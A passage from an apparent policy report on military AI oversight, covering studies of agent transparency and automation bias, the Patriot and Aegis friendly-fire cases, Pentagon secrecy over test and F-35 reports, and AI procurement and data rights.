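They also did not expect more transparency to produce more trust, since a display that reveals a system is unreliable should make people trust it less. They wanted a high rate of acceptance when the agent was right and a high rate of rejection when it was wrong. They expected transparency to increase operators' workload, because there would be more to read.

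*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the idea on people who managed several kinds of unmanned vehicle through a computer. For each mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a second-best plan. Every participant did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

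As the agent became more transparent, participants performed better, trusted it more and found the system more usable, without a rise in workload or response times. The gain in performance is the important result. The gain in trust is less clearly a benefit, because the agent's first recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions at every level of transparency.

Much of the benefit probably arose because the operators knew things the agent had not considered. If operators know that the commander wants to avoid a certain village, and the display shows that the agent chose its route purely for speed, they can see what it has overlooked. Someone checking a detector's output often has no such advantage. Learning that the network relied on the front of a vehicle doesn't help much if the user can't tell from the same blurred image whether the vehicle is a bus. Mercado and colleagues' result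 is therefore more encouraging for software that plans operations than for software that recognises targets.

Other tests of the model had similar results. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) covers infantry working with a ground robot and a person managing a mixed team of robotic vehicles with an agent's help. Overall performance improved with transparency, and users calibrated their trust in the agent better. All this work has links to the University of Central Florida, which helped to develop the model, so replication by researchers with no stake in it would be valuable.

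Showing uncertainty had a more complicated effect. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) describes two studies in which trust grew as researchers added information but stopped growing when they also showed uncertainty, which isn't meant to increase trust. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface for managing unmanned vehicles, showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable, yet operators performed better and relied more on its key parts. If an armed force chose between interfaces by asking users which they preferred, it might reject the one that helped them most.

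The evidence on whether transparency slows decisions is mixed. Mercado and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research, in which transparency improved performance and trust calibration but increased workload and slowed people down. Even a small delay per flag adds up when a detector produces hundreds of them.

### Explanations that persuade too well

Language models can easily produce a fluent argument for almost any answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI assistance, cites earlier experiments in which written explanations supporting an AI's prediction caused users to over-rely on the AI. Users tended to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether they were accurate or logically coherent.

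But such an explanation isn't independent evidence. If one analyst identifies a vehicle as a launcher and a second agrees after examining another image, confidence should rise. If a model gives the same verdict and then writes three paragraphs defending it, the user gains nothing unless the paragraphs contain facts the user can check. Like the decision trees that imitate a neural network, the explanation may not even describe how the model reached its verdict. Marijan notes that some scholars call what people gain from such methods "ersatz understanding".

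The research was not done on soldiers, and officers who train to challenge one another's plans may be harder to persuade. But the Pentagon already gives its staff language models through GenAI.mil, so the effect could occur in military planning even when no targeting system is used.

*Adjust for Trust* proposes giving people supporting explanations only when their trust is low. It predicts that this would make people less likely to dismiss good advice, without an equal increase in their acceptance of bad advice. The idea fits the Israeli finding that explanations reduce aversion. But it would be risky in a targeting system, because low trust may be justified. A user who has correctly noticed that something is wrong would receive extra arguments for going ahead.

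Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite research showing that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to think critically about an output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For the launcher detector, this is an argument for showing the original image and a second view from another sensor before any explanation of the network's reasoning.

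### Who follows wrong advice?

Two related experiments measured influences other than explanations on how people use AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could usually change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

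In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with some background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

That interpretation is plausible, but the curve includes every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a person who switches less often may be more discerning or just more stubborn. Horowitz and Kahn report that among participants with little confidence in their own ability, accuracy in using AI advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased, which suggests discernment. Few participants were at the top of the scale, though, since only 25 answered both questions about AI correctly. Participants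 were also not randomly assigned their AI background, so the curve doesn't show that a course on AI would have the same effect.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough to check the answer, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

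Those percentages understate the risk of being misled, because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and members of the public an 18.2% chance, after adjustment for sex, age, skill at the task and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they don't claim to have proved it. Another possible explanation is that the surveys took place three years apart, during which AI became far more familiar. A third is that the public found the task harder. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have a good reason to take advice. However, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice in the adjusted analysis, which makes this third explanation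 less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The same study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds and presents this as algorithm aversion, but the figure is probably misleading. The total of 516 rounds is about the number of easy rounds in which 236 cadets would have received any AI advice, right or wrong. Many of the supposed rejections must therefore come from cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The experiment doesn't show that people reject good advice more readily than they accept bad advice.

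Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still in testing. The young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. A short statement about testing, without any explanation, was enough to change how much the cadets relied on the advice. Their trust looks calibrated, but the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the source described as well tested was no more reliable than the other. The cadets were relying on a claim they couldn't check, which in real service is sensible only if the people who write such statements have tested the system properly and report the results honestly.

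### Patriot and Aegis

None of the participants in these experiments were in combat. Horowitz and Kahn's participants answered a survey, and the cadets received a trivial amount of course credit for an exercise that took a median of 12 minutes. A real crew may work with the same system for months and then have seconds to decide whether to shoot. Long familiarity could make the crew better at spotting errors or make them complacent, and a short experiment can't show which.

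Accidents provide evidence from real crews, though without the controls of an experiment. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both find aircraft and missiles by radar, assess whether they are hostile and guide missiles towards them. Both can leave identification to a person, identify threats and let a person decide whether to fire, or fire by themselves unless a person stops them. Because the systems work so similarly, we can learn something about the Army and Navy from differences in how their crews use them.

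The Army's 2002 guidance for Patriot made automatic engagement the default, on the grounds that crews have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Critics said the Army's training emphasised "rote drills" over judgment. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust the system.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, Patriot was not in automatic mode, so a person had to confirm the engagement and did so even though the identification was wrong. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the incidents and blamed a series of human and machine failures, including the system's displays, its software and the way the Army chose to operate it.

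The Navy tended to rely on its crews more than on the machine. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a radar contact, and a 1991 training manual warns that the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft may malfunction. But distrust of the machine doesn't always lead to restraint. According to the same manual, if time is short and the correct reply has not arrived, the crew "must assume that the contact is an enemy".

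Wood treats the *Vincennes* disaster as a case of overconfidence in Aegis, but according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew, under extreme stress, reported it as military. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces both the *Vincennes* and the 2003 Patriot incidents to flaws in how the military buys and develops software.

Some of this disagreement is about emphasis. A crew can be confident in a system generally and still miss what it shows at the crucial moment, especially if the display is poor. Whichever account is right, the crew of the *Vincennes* already had correct information and didn't absorb it, and an explanation would have given them more to read.

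Ding also describes an earlier Patriot failure in which the computer lost precision in tracking missiles after running continuously for a long time. Technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they did not prioritise it because they doubted that operators would run the computer for so long without restarting it. The operators needed to be told how often to restart the computer, not how the tracking software worked, and the specialists needed to know how crews were really using the system.

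The comparison between the services shows that a human confirmation step can fail when orders and training push people to confirm. It can't establish which service's approach is safer, because Patriot and Aegis defend different things in different surroundings, the accidents are few, and a list of accidents leaves out how many correct decisions each crew made.

That possibility complicates the idea of automation bias. In their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell operators to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the officers who wrote the procedures. Early reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that searched for suspected combatants in Gaza, described operators who had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence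 that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, a better explanation on the operator's screen would not have changed the commanders' decision, which mattered most.

### Explanation, uncertainty or practice?

None of these experiments directly compares explanations, displays of uncertainty and training, so any advice about choosing between them is partly inference. The choice probably depends on what kind of mistake the system makes and how long the user has to notice it.

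An explanation is most useful when the user knows something relevant that the system doesn't and has enough time to check the explanation against it. Users of planning software are often in this position. For example, a staff officer with an hour to review a proposed supply route can benefit from seeing the assumptions behind it, especially if the software lists them in a form the officer can check against recent reports.

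Displaying uncertainty should work better when reliability varies from one output to the next and the user can act on it. An operator who sees that the detector has low confidence in its label for a vehicle can ask for another image, without knowing why the confidence is low. But the confidence figures must match how often the detector is right. About nine in ten of the vehicles it marks as 90% likely to be launchers should turn out to be launchers. If it assigns 99% confidence to wrong labels, it gives the operator a false reason to stop looking. Developers can check the figures on test images, but the figures may become inaccurate when the weather, the terrain or the enemy's camouflage changes.

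Practice is more promising when the same mistakes recur or when users have no time to read anything. A crew that has seen a detector confuse buses with launchers twenty times in training may recognise the error at a glance.

Better systems may require more of this practice. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and an operator checks 50 a day, the operator will encounter an error about once every 20 days and may not notice it. Trainers can plant known errors in exercises to get people used to finding them. They also need to include plenty of correct outputs, or crews may learn to reject good advice. When an update changes the errors the system makes, they need to repeat the training.

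In the fastest engagements, all of these aids may arrive too late. The commander then mainly influences which mode the crew uses, which targets the system may engage and when to switch it off. Those choices require test results and knowledge of the surroundings, and the commander can make them before any alarm sounds.

Better individual decisions also don't guarantee fewer mistakes overall. Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes how decision-support systems affect people's responses to each recommendation from how they affect the number of targets an armed force can find and attack. Suppose good explanations and training cut the share of strikes that hit the wrong target from 4% to 2%, while the software raises the number of strikes from 100 to 300. Wrong strikes would still rise from four to six.

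## How does secrecy limit what overseers can learn?

Much of what overseers want to know about military AI is secret, and some of it should be, because an enemy who learns how a system fails can make it fail. But the officials who decide what to withhold usually work for the organisation the information might embarrass, and outsiders can't fully check their reasons without seeing what they withheld. In 2026 the Pentagon went further and took down unclassified test reports, some of which had been public for 25 years.

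### Classification and lesser restrictions

Classification legally restricts information to people with security clearance because its release would harm national security. A 2009 executive order set three levels, according to whether release could be expected to cause damage (Confidential), serious damage (Secret) or exceptionally grave damage (Top Secret). The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. However, the officials who classify information are also the first to judge whether the classification is proper.

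To see a classified document, a person needs a clearance and must need the document for their work. For the most sensitive programmes, they must also be on a list of approved people. Members of Congress don't need clearances, but their staff do. The Pentagon can also limit its briefings on a few programmes to the senior members of the defence committees. Cleared people can read the most sensitive material only in secure rooms. According to a letter to the defence secretary published by Senator Warren's office (2026), GAO found that the test office's staff had lost some of their access to such rooms in a 2025 reorganisation.

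Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is material that the government restricts but does not classify, such as technical manuals or a company's commercial data. Readers need an official reason to see it, but no clearance. Journalists and voters have no official reason, so a CUI label keeps the material from them much as classification would.

Here is what each restriction could hide about the launcher detector from earlier sections.

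| Restriction | Who can still see the information | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Cleared people who need it for their work | Detection rates by terrain, decoys that work, strikes in which units used the detector |
| Special access programme | People on an approved list | That the detector exists |
| CUI | Officials, contractors and some allies with an official reason | Software defects, delays, unclassified test results |

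A document that contains a sensitive paragraph can still be published in part. GAO wrote a classified report on munitions stocks in September 2026 and later released a public version, which Defense Daily's *Pentagon Needs Overarching Munitions Plan, GAO Says* describes. Producing a public version takes work because someone has to review the text and justify each cut.

### The case for keeping weaknesses secret

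Armed forces have always hidden the weak points of their weapons, and AI gives them more reasons to do so. Toh and Ayoub report that relatively basic electronic jamming easily foiled autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine. A published test report would reveal such a weakness to an enemy, who would normally have to discover it by experiment and lose people and equipment in the process.

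Suppose the detector finds 99% of launchers in the open but only 60% of those under camouflage netting. If the enemy keeps one launcher in ten under nets, the detector finds about 95% overall. An enemy who reads the 99% and 60% figures in a test report will buy more nets, even without seeing the source code. Once every launcher is under a net, the detector misses 40 in 100 instead of about 5.

A flaw in the software also affects every unit that runs the same version, so a pattern of paint that makes one detector label a launcher as a bus will work against all of them. Operators may not notice, since a launcher that the detector misses never appears on the screen. Even test data that contain no failures can be revealing, because a sample image shows how sharp the camera is and a set of training images shows where the drones have been.

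Officials can also argue that harmless facts become harmful in combination. Suppose a reader learns from a test report that the detector performs poorly in snow, from a contract notice that a northern brigade will receive it in November, and from a budget document that a better sensor will arrive in two years. The reader then knows that the brigade will depend on a weak tool for two winters. American lawyers call this the mosaic theory, and the 2009 order includes a version of it that lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals something the items don't reveal separately.

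AI strengthens this argument. A team of analysts might need months to compare thousands of pages of old reports with contracts and budgets, but a language model can do a first pass in hours. Officials can no longer rely on the volume of public documents to hide the connections between them.

The mosaic argument has no obvious limit, because almost any fact could help an enemy when combined with others. To justify withholding a particular fact, officials would have to estimate how much it adds to what an enemy can already find out, and weigh that against what overseers lose. Secrecy also stops protecting a weakness once the enemy discovers it. After that, it only hides the problem from legislators, allies and soldiers in other units who might have avoided it.

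### Deeks's double black box

A security clearance removes most of the difficulty of inspecting an ordinary secret weapon such as a missile, because engineers can take it apart and explain how it works. Inspectors cleared to see a neural network would still have trouble understanding how it works. Ashley Deeks's *The Double Black Box* (2025) examines how these two black boxes, government secrecy and the opacity of the AI system itself, together hamper the people who are supposed to check the government.

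Secrecy also makes the opacity worse. Outside researchers have found many faults in public AI models by trying them out, without understanding how the models work inside. Only official testers can try a secret system, so an armed force will take longer to discover rare errors, which take many tests to find.

*Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) summarises a lecture in which Deeks argued that AI will worsen existing oversight problems. Lawyers already struggle to identify unlawful activity in secret programmes, and now they must also work out whether an AI tool complies with the law. Officials will find it harder to judge whether a policy works if they can't assess the recommendations behind it. Software errors will make it harder to decide who was responsible, and the government will be able to cite the machine's complexity as well as classification when it declines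 to justify a decision.

Government lawyers matter most at the start because they can object before an operation takes place. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) reviews Deeks's book and singles out its account of these lawyers as a real contribution. The lawyers will struggle to trace the data that shaped a system, especially when a contractor trained it. For instance, a lawyer reviewing the launcher detector for use in a city would want to know whether its training images included city buses. If the contractor bought the images from another company, perhaps nobody in the Pentagon knows.

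Legislators have less access than these lawyers. According to Deeks, they won't necessarily know what makes an AI weapon fail, how much autonomy it has or whether it contributed to civilian deaths, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. If the Pentagon tells a committee that a strike hit a bus but doesn't mention that a detector had labelled the bus a launcher, the committee will ask about the pilot rather than the detector. More information would do little to change the minds of legislators who don't want to ask much. Deeks says there may be many of them, because both parties regard AI as essential to competing with China.

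Courts are the last to get involved because they must wait for somebody to bring a case, and a person who doesn't know that an AI system singled them out has little basis for one. Courts also usually defer to the executive on national security.

Faiza Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, accepts this diagnosis but doubts several of the remedies. Deeks wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk uses, with notification requirements similar to those for covert action. Patel points out that such rules suit separate, identifiable events, whereas software that supports battlefield command may run continuously, so it's unclear what would count as an event to report. Even if legislators received a full account of the system's data and outputs, they might lack the expertise to evaluate it.

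Deeks also calls for "radical transparency" from the executive about how it intends to use AI. Patel replies that this could produce either useful detail or boilerplate, and she isn't optimistic given how secretive the agencies are. She also doubts that the court which approves foreign intelligence surveillance would demand a system's error rates and training data unless Congress told it to. She thinks Deeks should have said more about the rules the executive has written for itself. For example, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" human judgment without saying what is appropriate or who decides.

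Patel's best evidence is that Congress required the government to review the surveillance court's important opinions for declassification, and the government then released parts of them. The public learned how certain surveillance programmes worked and whether agencies had obeyed the court. The government had long hidden those programmes entirely, so it can evidently release more than it usually says it can. The precedent is weaker for targeting software. A legal opinion can describe what an agency did without helping anyone evade it, but publishing a useful test result would often help people evade the software.

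Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box* reports a different objection from Martin Lederman, a law professor at Georgetown. He asked whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. It may not, but overseers can't start by assuming that a system is accurate, because that is one of the main things they are trying to find out.

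Lederman also thought that politics had weakened the government's own lawyers, because intelligence staff now risk dismissal for not giving the president what he wants. If he is right, a lawyer could have full access to a perfectly explainable system and still not object to it. Deeks said she had become more pessimistic about technology companies as a check, because they seemed less interested in ethics than they had been when she began the book.

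### Secret lists of AI systems

Overseers can't ask about a system they don't know exists. Civilian departments such as Homeland Security publish inventories of some of their AI uses, but the Pentagon keeps an inventory that CDAO (2024) describes as "internal" in a statement on compliance with federal AI rules. Overseers can't rely on budgets to find these systems either. Toh and Ayoub found that defence bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending.

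KJZZ calls GAO's October 2026 audit a rare look inside, but auditors surveyed officials from only ten of more than 300 projects. Without a public list of projects, readers can't tell whether those ten were typical.

A full list of the Pentagon's AI projects could help an enemy. A title such as "finding launchers under snow" would reveal what the Pentagon is worried about and what it plans to do. That is a reason to withhold some titles, but not to withhold how many systems help to select targets or how many have passed realistic tests. GAO has already published the total number of AI use cases.

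In October 2024, President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 created a more systematic record of risky uses of AI. The White House's accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited some uses and labelled others "high-impact" because of their risks to safety, rights or international norms. FedScoop reported that the prohibited uses included certain casualty estimates. Agencies had to list their high-impact uses every year. For each of these uses, they also had to assess the risks, test the system in a realistic context, train its operators and ensure human oversight, according to a summary by DataGuidance.

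Patel points out that the memorandum had no provision for publishing the lists. Staff who oversaw AI had to write annual reports, with unclassified versions for the public "to the greatest extent practicable", but agencies decided what was practicable. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the required safeguards for a particular system, for instance if the safeguards would seriously impede critical operations. These officers were responsible for promoting AI as well as for making sure it was safe, so an officer deciding on a waiver might also have wanted the system in use. An outsider could not have known whether a given targeting tool was on one of the lists, or whether it had met the requirements or received a waiver.

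On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum contains no comparable framework of prohibited uses and minimum safeguards.

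The president gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. Defence and intelligence officials were also told to prepare standard methods for testing AI, which they may publish "where appropriate". But the president ordered a classified annex by the same date, and people without access to it can't know whether it adds safeguards or exceptions.

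Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who oversaw policy on emerging capabilities, sees more continuity than change between the two memoranda. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), he notes that both hold human commanders responsible for how they use AI, though he questions whether people will trust the Trump White House to carry that out. However, a chain of command mainly informs superiors and does little to help a legislator who wants a list of risky systems.

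The lists of high-impact uses were never public, so the repeal changed less for the public than EPIC's criticism might suggest. The bigger loss may be inside the government, where a privacy officer or inspector could previously point to a presidential order that required the lists to exist.

### The F-35 report and the missing test reports

Two decisions in the summer of 2026 showed how the Pentagon applies these arguments to documents it used to release. Neither was specifically about AI, but both affected reports from which the public learns whether expensive weapons work, and many such weapons now use AI. For example, Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, will rely on AI to detect and counter missiles, according to Toh and Ayoub.

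The first decision concerned the F-35 fighter programme, which Congress has required GAO to review every year since 2005. GAO completed its latest review on 25 June, but Pentagon officials concluded that it contained CUI, and only its title became public. A GAO director said this had never happened to one of the agency's acquisition reviews, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time in over 20 years* (2026). Congress's four defence committees still received the report. American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report* notes that the Pentagon did not say which information was sensitive.

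The previous edition, which gives an idea of the usual contents, found that Lockheed Martin delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all late, by an average of 238 days. A $1.9 billion hardware and software upgrade was about three years behind schedule, according to *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026). These facts embarrass the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin, but it's hard to see how an enemy would use most of them in battle.

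In the same month, GAO published a different F-35 report, *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). It found that the share of time the aircraft could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025, and the share of time it could perform all of them fell from 38% to 25%. An enemy planning a war would probably find these figures more useful than the delivery dates. If the Pentagon could tolerate their release, the other report can't have been withheld simply because it described the F-35's problems.

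The withheld report may still contain more sensitive material. It deals with modernisation, and an enemy could benefit from knowing exactly what unfinished software prevents the aircraft from doing. That would justify removing the relevant passages, but it would justify removing the entire report only if the sensitive material ran throughout it. Outsiders can't check whether it does, and the Pentagon was in effect deciding whether the public could read an audit of its own work.

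Secrecy has affected allies too. In Britain, a partner in the programme, a defence minister told Parliament in September that his department had not seen the report. Canada, which plans to buy the aircraft, has refused to say whether it received a copy (Pugliese, 2026, *Reports outline litany of F-35 problems, but is RCAF paying attention?*). Deeks hopes that foreign allies can provide some of the oversight that Congress and the courts don't, but they can hardly do so if they can't read the audits of weapons they are buying.

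On 30 July the test office restricted access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports, which summarise how major weapons performed in realistic trials. Readers now need a military identity card, which requires an FBI background check. The Pentagon justified the restriction with a modern form of the combination argument. It said adversaries could use AI to turn scattered, unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026).

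Security is a weak reason for hiding the old reports, because any government that wanted them had up to 25 years to download them and can run new AI tools on its own copies. The files also remained on the Pentagon's website. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, could still open them through direct links on 17 August and then published its own archive (POGO, 2026). Hiding the reports therefore made them harder for ordinary readers to find but did almost nothing to stop a foreign intelligence service.

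The argument for secrecy is stronger for future reports, which an enemy doesn't yet have and which would describe current weaknesses. An official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft for *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* did not make clear whether future reports will be public. But the public versions already leave out a good deal. The test office has long put some of its findings, including its annual assessment of missile defence, in separate classified reports, according to DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024. To justify hiding the unclassified findings too, the Pentagon would need to show that they are dangerous in combination.

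Congress has also considered how much of this information should be public. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross accept in their August letter that some findings must be classified. They quote a law requiring the director, if the annual report is classified or controlled, to also give Congress an unclassified version free of "safeguarding or dissemination controls". POGO cites a second law, which requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress online, and says the removal appears to break both. A court might disagree, but outsiders can assess this part of the dispute because the statutes are public.

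Earlier officials had also tried to restrict access to the reports. The Pentagon briefly took them off its website after the attacks of September 2001, but still gave printed copies to news organisations. Under President Biden, it planned to mark the reports as CUI, but dropped the plan after a public backlash. Senator Warren's office (2025) says that in 2022 she secured a provision in the annual defence law reaffirming the importance of keeping the reports public. Amy Henninger, who now directs the test office, promised at her 2025 nomination hearing to inform the public "to the maximum extent possible".

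Some critics think the Pentagon mainly wants to avoid scrutiny. In *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Military Times, 2026), Gabe Murphy of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense calls it "suspicious" that the Pentagon made deep cuts to the test office before it asked for a much larger budget. His example is Golden Dome, which defence officials say will cost about $175 billion, though other estimates put the cost at $1.2 trillion or more over two decades. Voters who can't read test results have little basis for deciding whether the project deserves such priority.

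The timing gives some grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't establish a motive. Nor does hiding the information prove that the weapons are bad, because officials would also have a reason to hide the faults of a generally excellent weapon. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, therefore overstates the case when he tells Responsible Statecraft that the secrecy is "proof positive" that American weapons are "garbage".

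Warren and Norcross asked the Pentagon to restore the reports and to answer their questions by 26 August. News outlets reported no reversal through the autumn, and the F-35 review was still secret in November.

### Protection or protection from criticism?

One way to separate the two is to ask what an enemy could do with a fact that it couldn't do before. Knowing that the launcher detector is two years late, costs three times its original price and has never had a realistic test wouldn't help an enemy hide a launcher, though the lack of testing might encourage it. Legislators need these facts to decide whether to fund the detector before other projects. When the Pentagon withholds them, the people who manage or sell the system usually benefit most.

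Knowing exactly when a system fails helps both enemies and overseers. If netting defeats a detector, a committee deciding whether to buy 1,000 more should know that, and so should every unit that uses one. They can learn this without it being published. The public could learn that the detector failed one of its main tests without learning which one, though even then an enemy would know that there is a weakness to look for.

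How long a test result should stay secret also depends on the kind of weakness it reveals. Engineers can sometimes retrain a network to recognise launchers under nets, and the old result then loses most of its value to an enemy. But a camera that can't see through cloud will have that limit for as long as the aircraft carries it. Keeping every test report secret for 20 years would therefore hide many software faults for far too long, while releasing them all after two years could expose physical limits that still matter.

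Outsiders can say with some confidence that removing the old test reports protected very little, because many copies existed. They can't judge whether withholding the F-35 review protected more, because the answer depends on the unpublished passages. They also can't judge how agencies used waivers under Memorandum 25, or what the classified annex to its replacement allows.

The combination argument is especially hard to test in public. The Pentagon could ask a team with ordinary AI tools to profile a weapon's weaknesses using only the public reports, and ask engineers whether the profile revealed anything an enemy would not already know. The Pentagon could publish the exercise if the profile revealed nothing new, and its case for secrecy would be much weaker. But if the profile revealed something serious, the Pentagon would have good reason to keep the result secret, and the public would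 have to rely on the word of someone who had access but no stake in the answer.

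## Can a military see inside the systems it buys?

A military can test almost any AI system it buys, but it can look inside only as far as the contract and the supplier allow. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023, according to a Stanford finding cited in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). A military that wants one of these models has to buy it from people who know far more about it. Security clearances don't close this gap, because the company holds the missing information, not the government.

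### What suppliers keep to themselves

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. Its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret, and the legal protection ends once it becomes public. The company that makes the launcher detector might treat its network design, its choice of training images and its failed experiments as trade secrets. A rival could use the record of failed experiments to avoid repeating them, but that record is also what a military tester would most like to read.

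Data rights are the buyer's legal permissions to use, copy and share software and technical documents. In American defence contracts they depend largely on who paid for development and whether the product is commercial.

| Who paid to develop the detector's software | What the Pentagon may normally do with it |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon alone | Use it, change it and share it for any purpose |
| The Pentagon and the supplier together | Use it for government purposes, which can include giving it to a rival company to maintain |
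| The supplier alone | Run it and adapt it, but seldom show it to another company |
| The supplier, which also sells it commercially | Whatever the supplier's ordinary licence allows |

These permissions are of little use if the Pentagon never receives the material they cover. That can happen when the contract doesn't require the supplier to deliver the source code, training images or test reports.

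Officials have to settle which rights they need before they sign a contract, when they know least about the system. Staff at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran Maven's image analysis, told GAO they had trouble working out which rights they needed to keep later contracts competitive. After a two-day meeting on the subject with lawyers and contracting staff, they still wanted more training. Officials at FEMA, the civilian disaster agency, bought a tool that assesses storm damage from aerial images, then found that they couldn't share its outputs with other federal and state agencies because they hadn't obtained the rights.

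Undisclosed training data can also make a test misleading. Suppose the detector finds 99% of the launchers in images it was trained on but only 85% in new ones. If half of the Pentagon's test images are in the supplier's training set, the detector will score 92%, and testers who don't know about the overlap will believe the figure. The White House budget office advises agencies to test with data that the supplier can't access and that resemble real conditions as closely as possible. This works if the government has such images, but a supplier that has spent years working with a military's drone video may already have seen most of them.

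### When the supplier changes the model

Most of the contracts GAO examined were for AI as a service, in which the supplier provides the software and its outputs on a continuing basis. Officials often prefer this because AI needs regular checking and adjustment. But a unit may end up using a different version of the system from the one testers approved months earlier.

An update can raise a detector's average score while making it worse for some users. Suppose nine in ten of the supplier's test images show launchers in the open and one in ten shows them in snow. The old version finds 90% of launchers in the open and 80% in snow, for an average of 89%. The new version finds 96% in the open but only 60% in snow, for an average of 92.4%. A buyer who sees only the averages will welcome the update, but a brigade operating in snow will miss 40% of launchers instead of 20%.

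GAO warns of "model drift", a fall in reliability over time that can affect software even when the buyer refuses updates. The buyer therefore needs to retest a system both when the supplier changes it and when its surroundings change.

### What different contracts let the buyer ask

Standard federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which has ready-made clauses on costs, audits and intellectual property. When a large contract is awarded without competition, the supplier normally must certify its cost figures so that officials can judge whether the price is fair.

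When a company also sells a product to the public, the government can buy it through a faster commercial procedure. This generally exempts the supplier from certifying its costs, and the buyer usually accepts something close to the ordinary commercial licence. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy commercial products as much as possible. The procedure makes sense for word processors, which millions of customers have already tried. But few private customers use software for tasks like finding missile launchers, so a product's commercial popularity is weak evidence of how well it works as a targeting tool.

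An "other transaction" agreement is exempt from standard procurement rules. Congress first allowed these agreements in 1989, for research at the Pentagon's advanced projects agency, and later extended them to prototypes and production across the department. The standard clauses on costs and oversight apply only if officials write them in. An expert negotiator could use that freedom to demand more information about an AI model than a standard contract would provide, but an official in a hurry might forget to ask for any.

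GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) puts the Pentagon's commitments through these agreements at $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. The figures cover all kinds of technology, not just AI. Most of the growth had happened by 2021, when the total was nearly $17 billion after adjustment for inflation. The agreements became more important for AI in March 2025, when the defence secretary made them the default under the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software. That July, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies.

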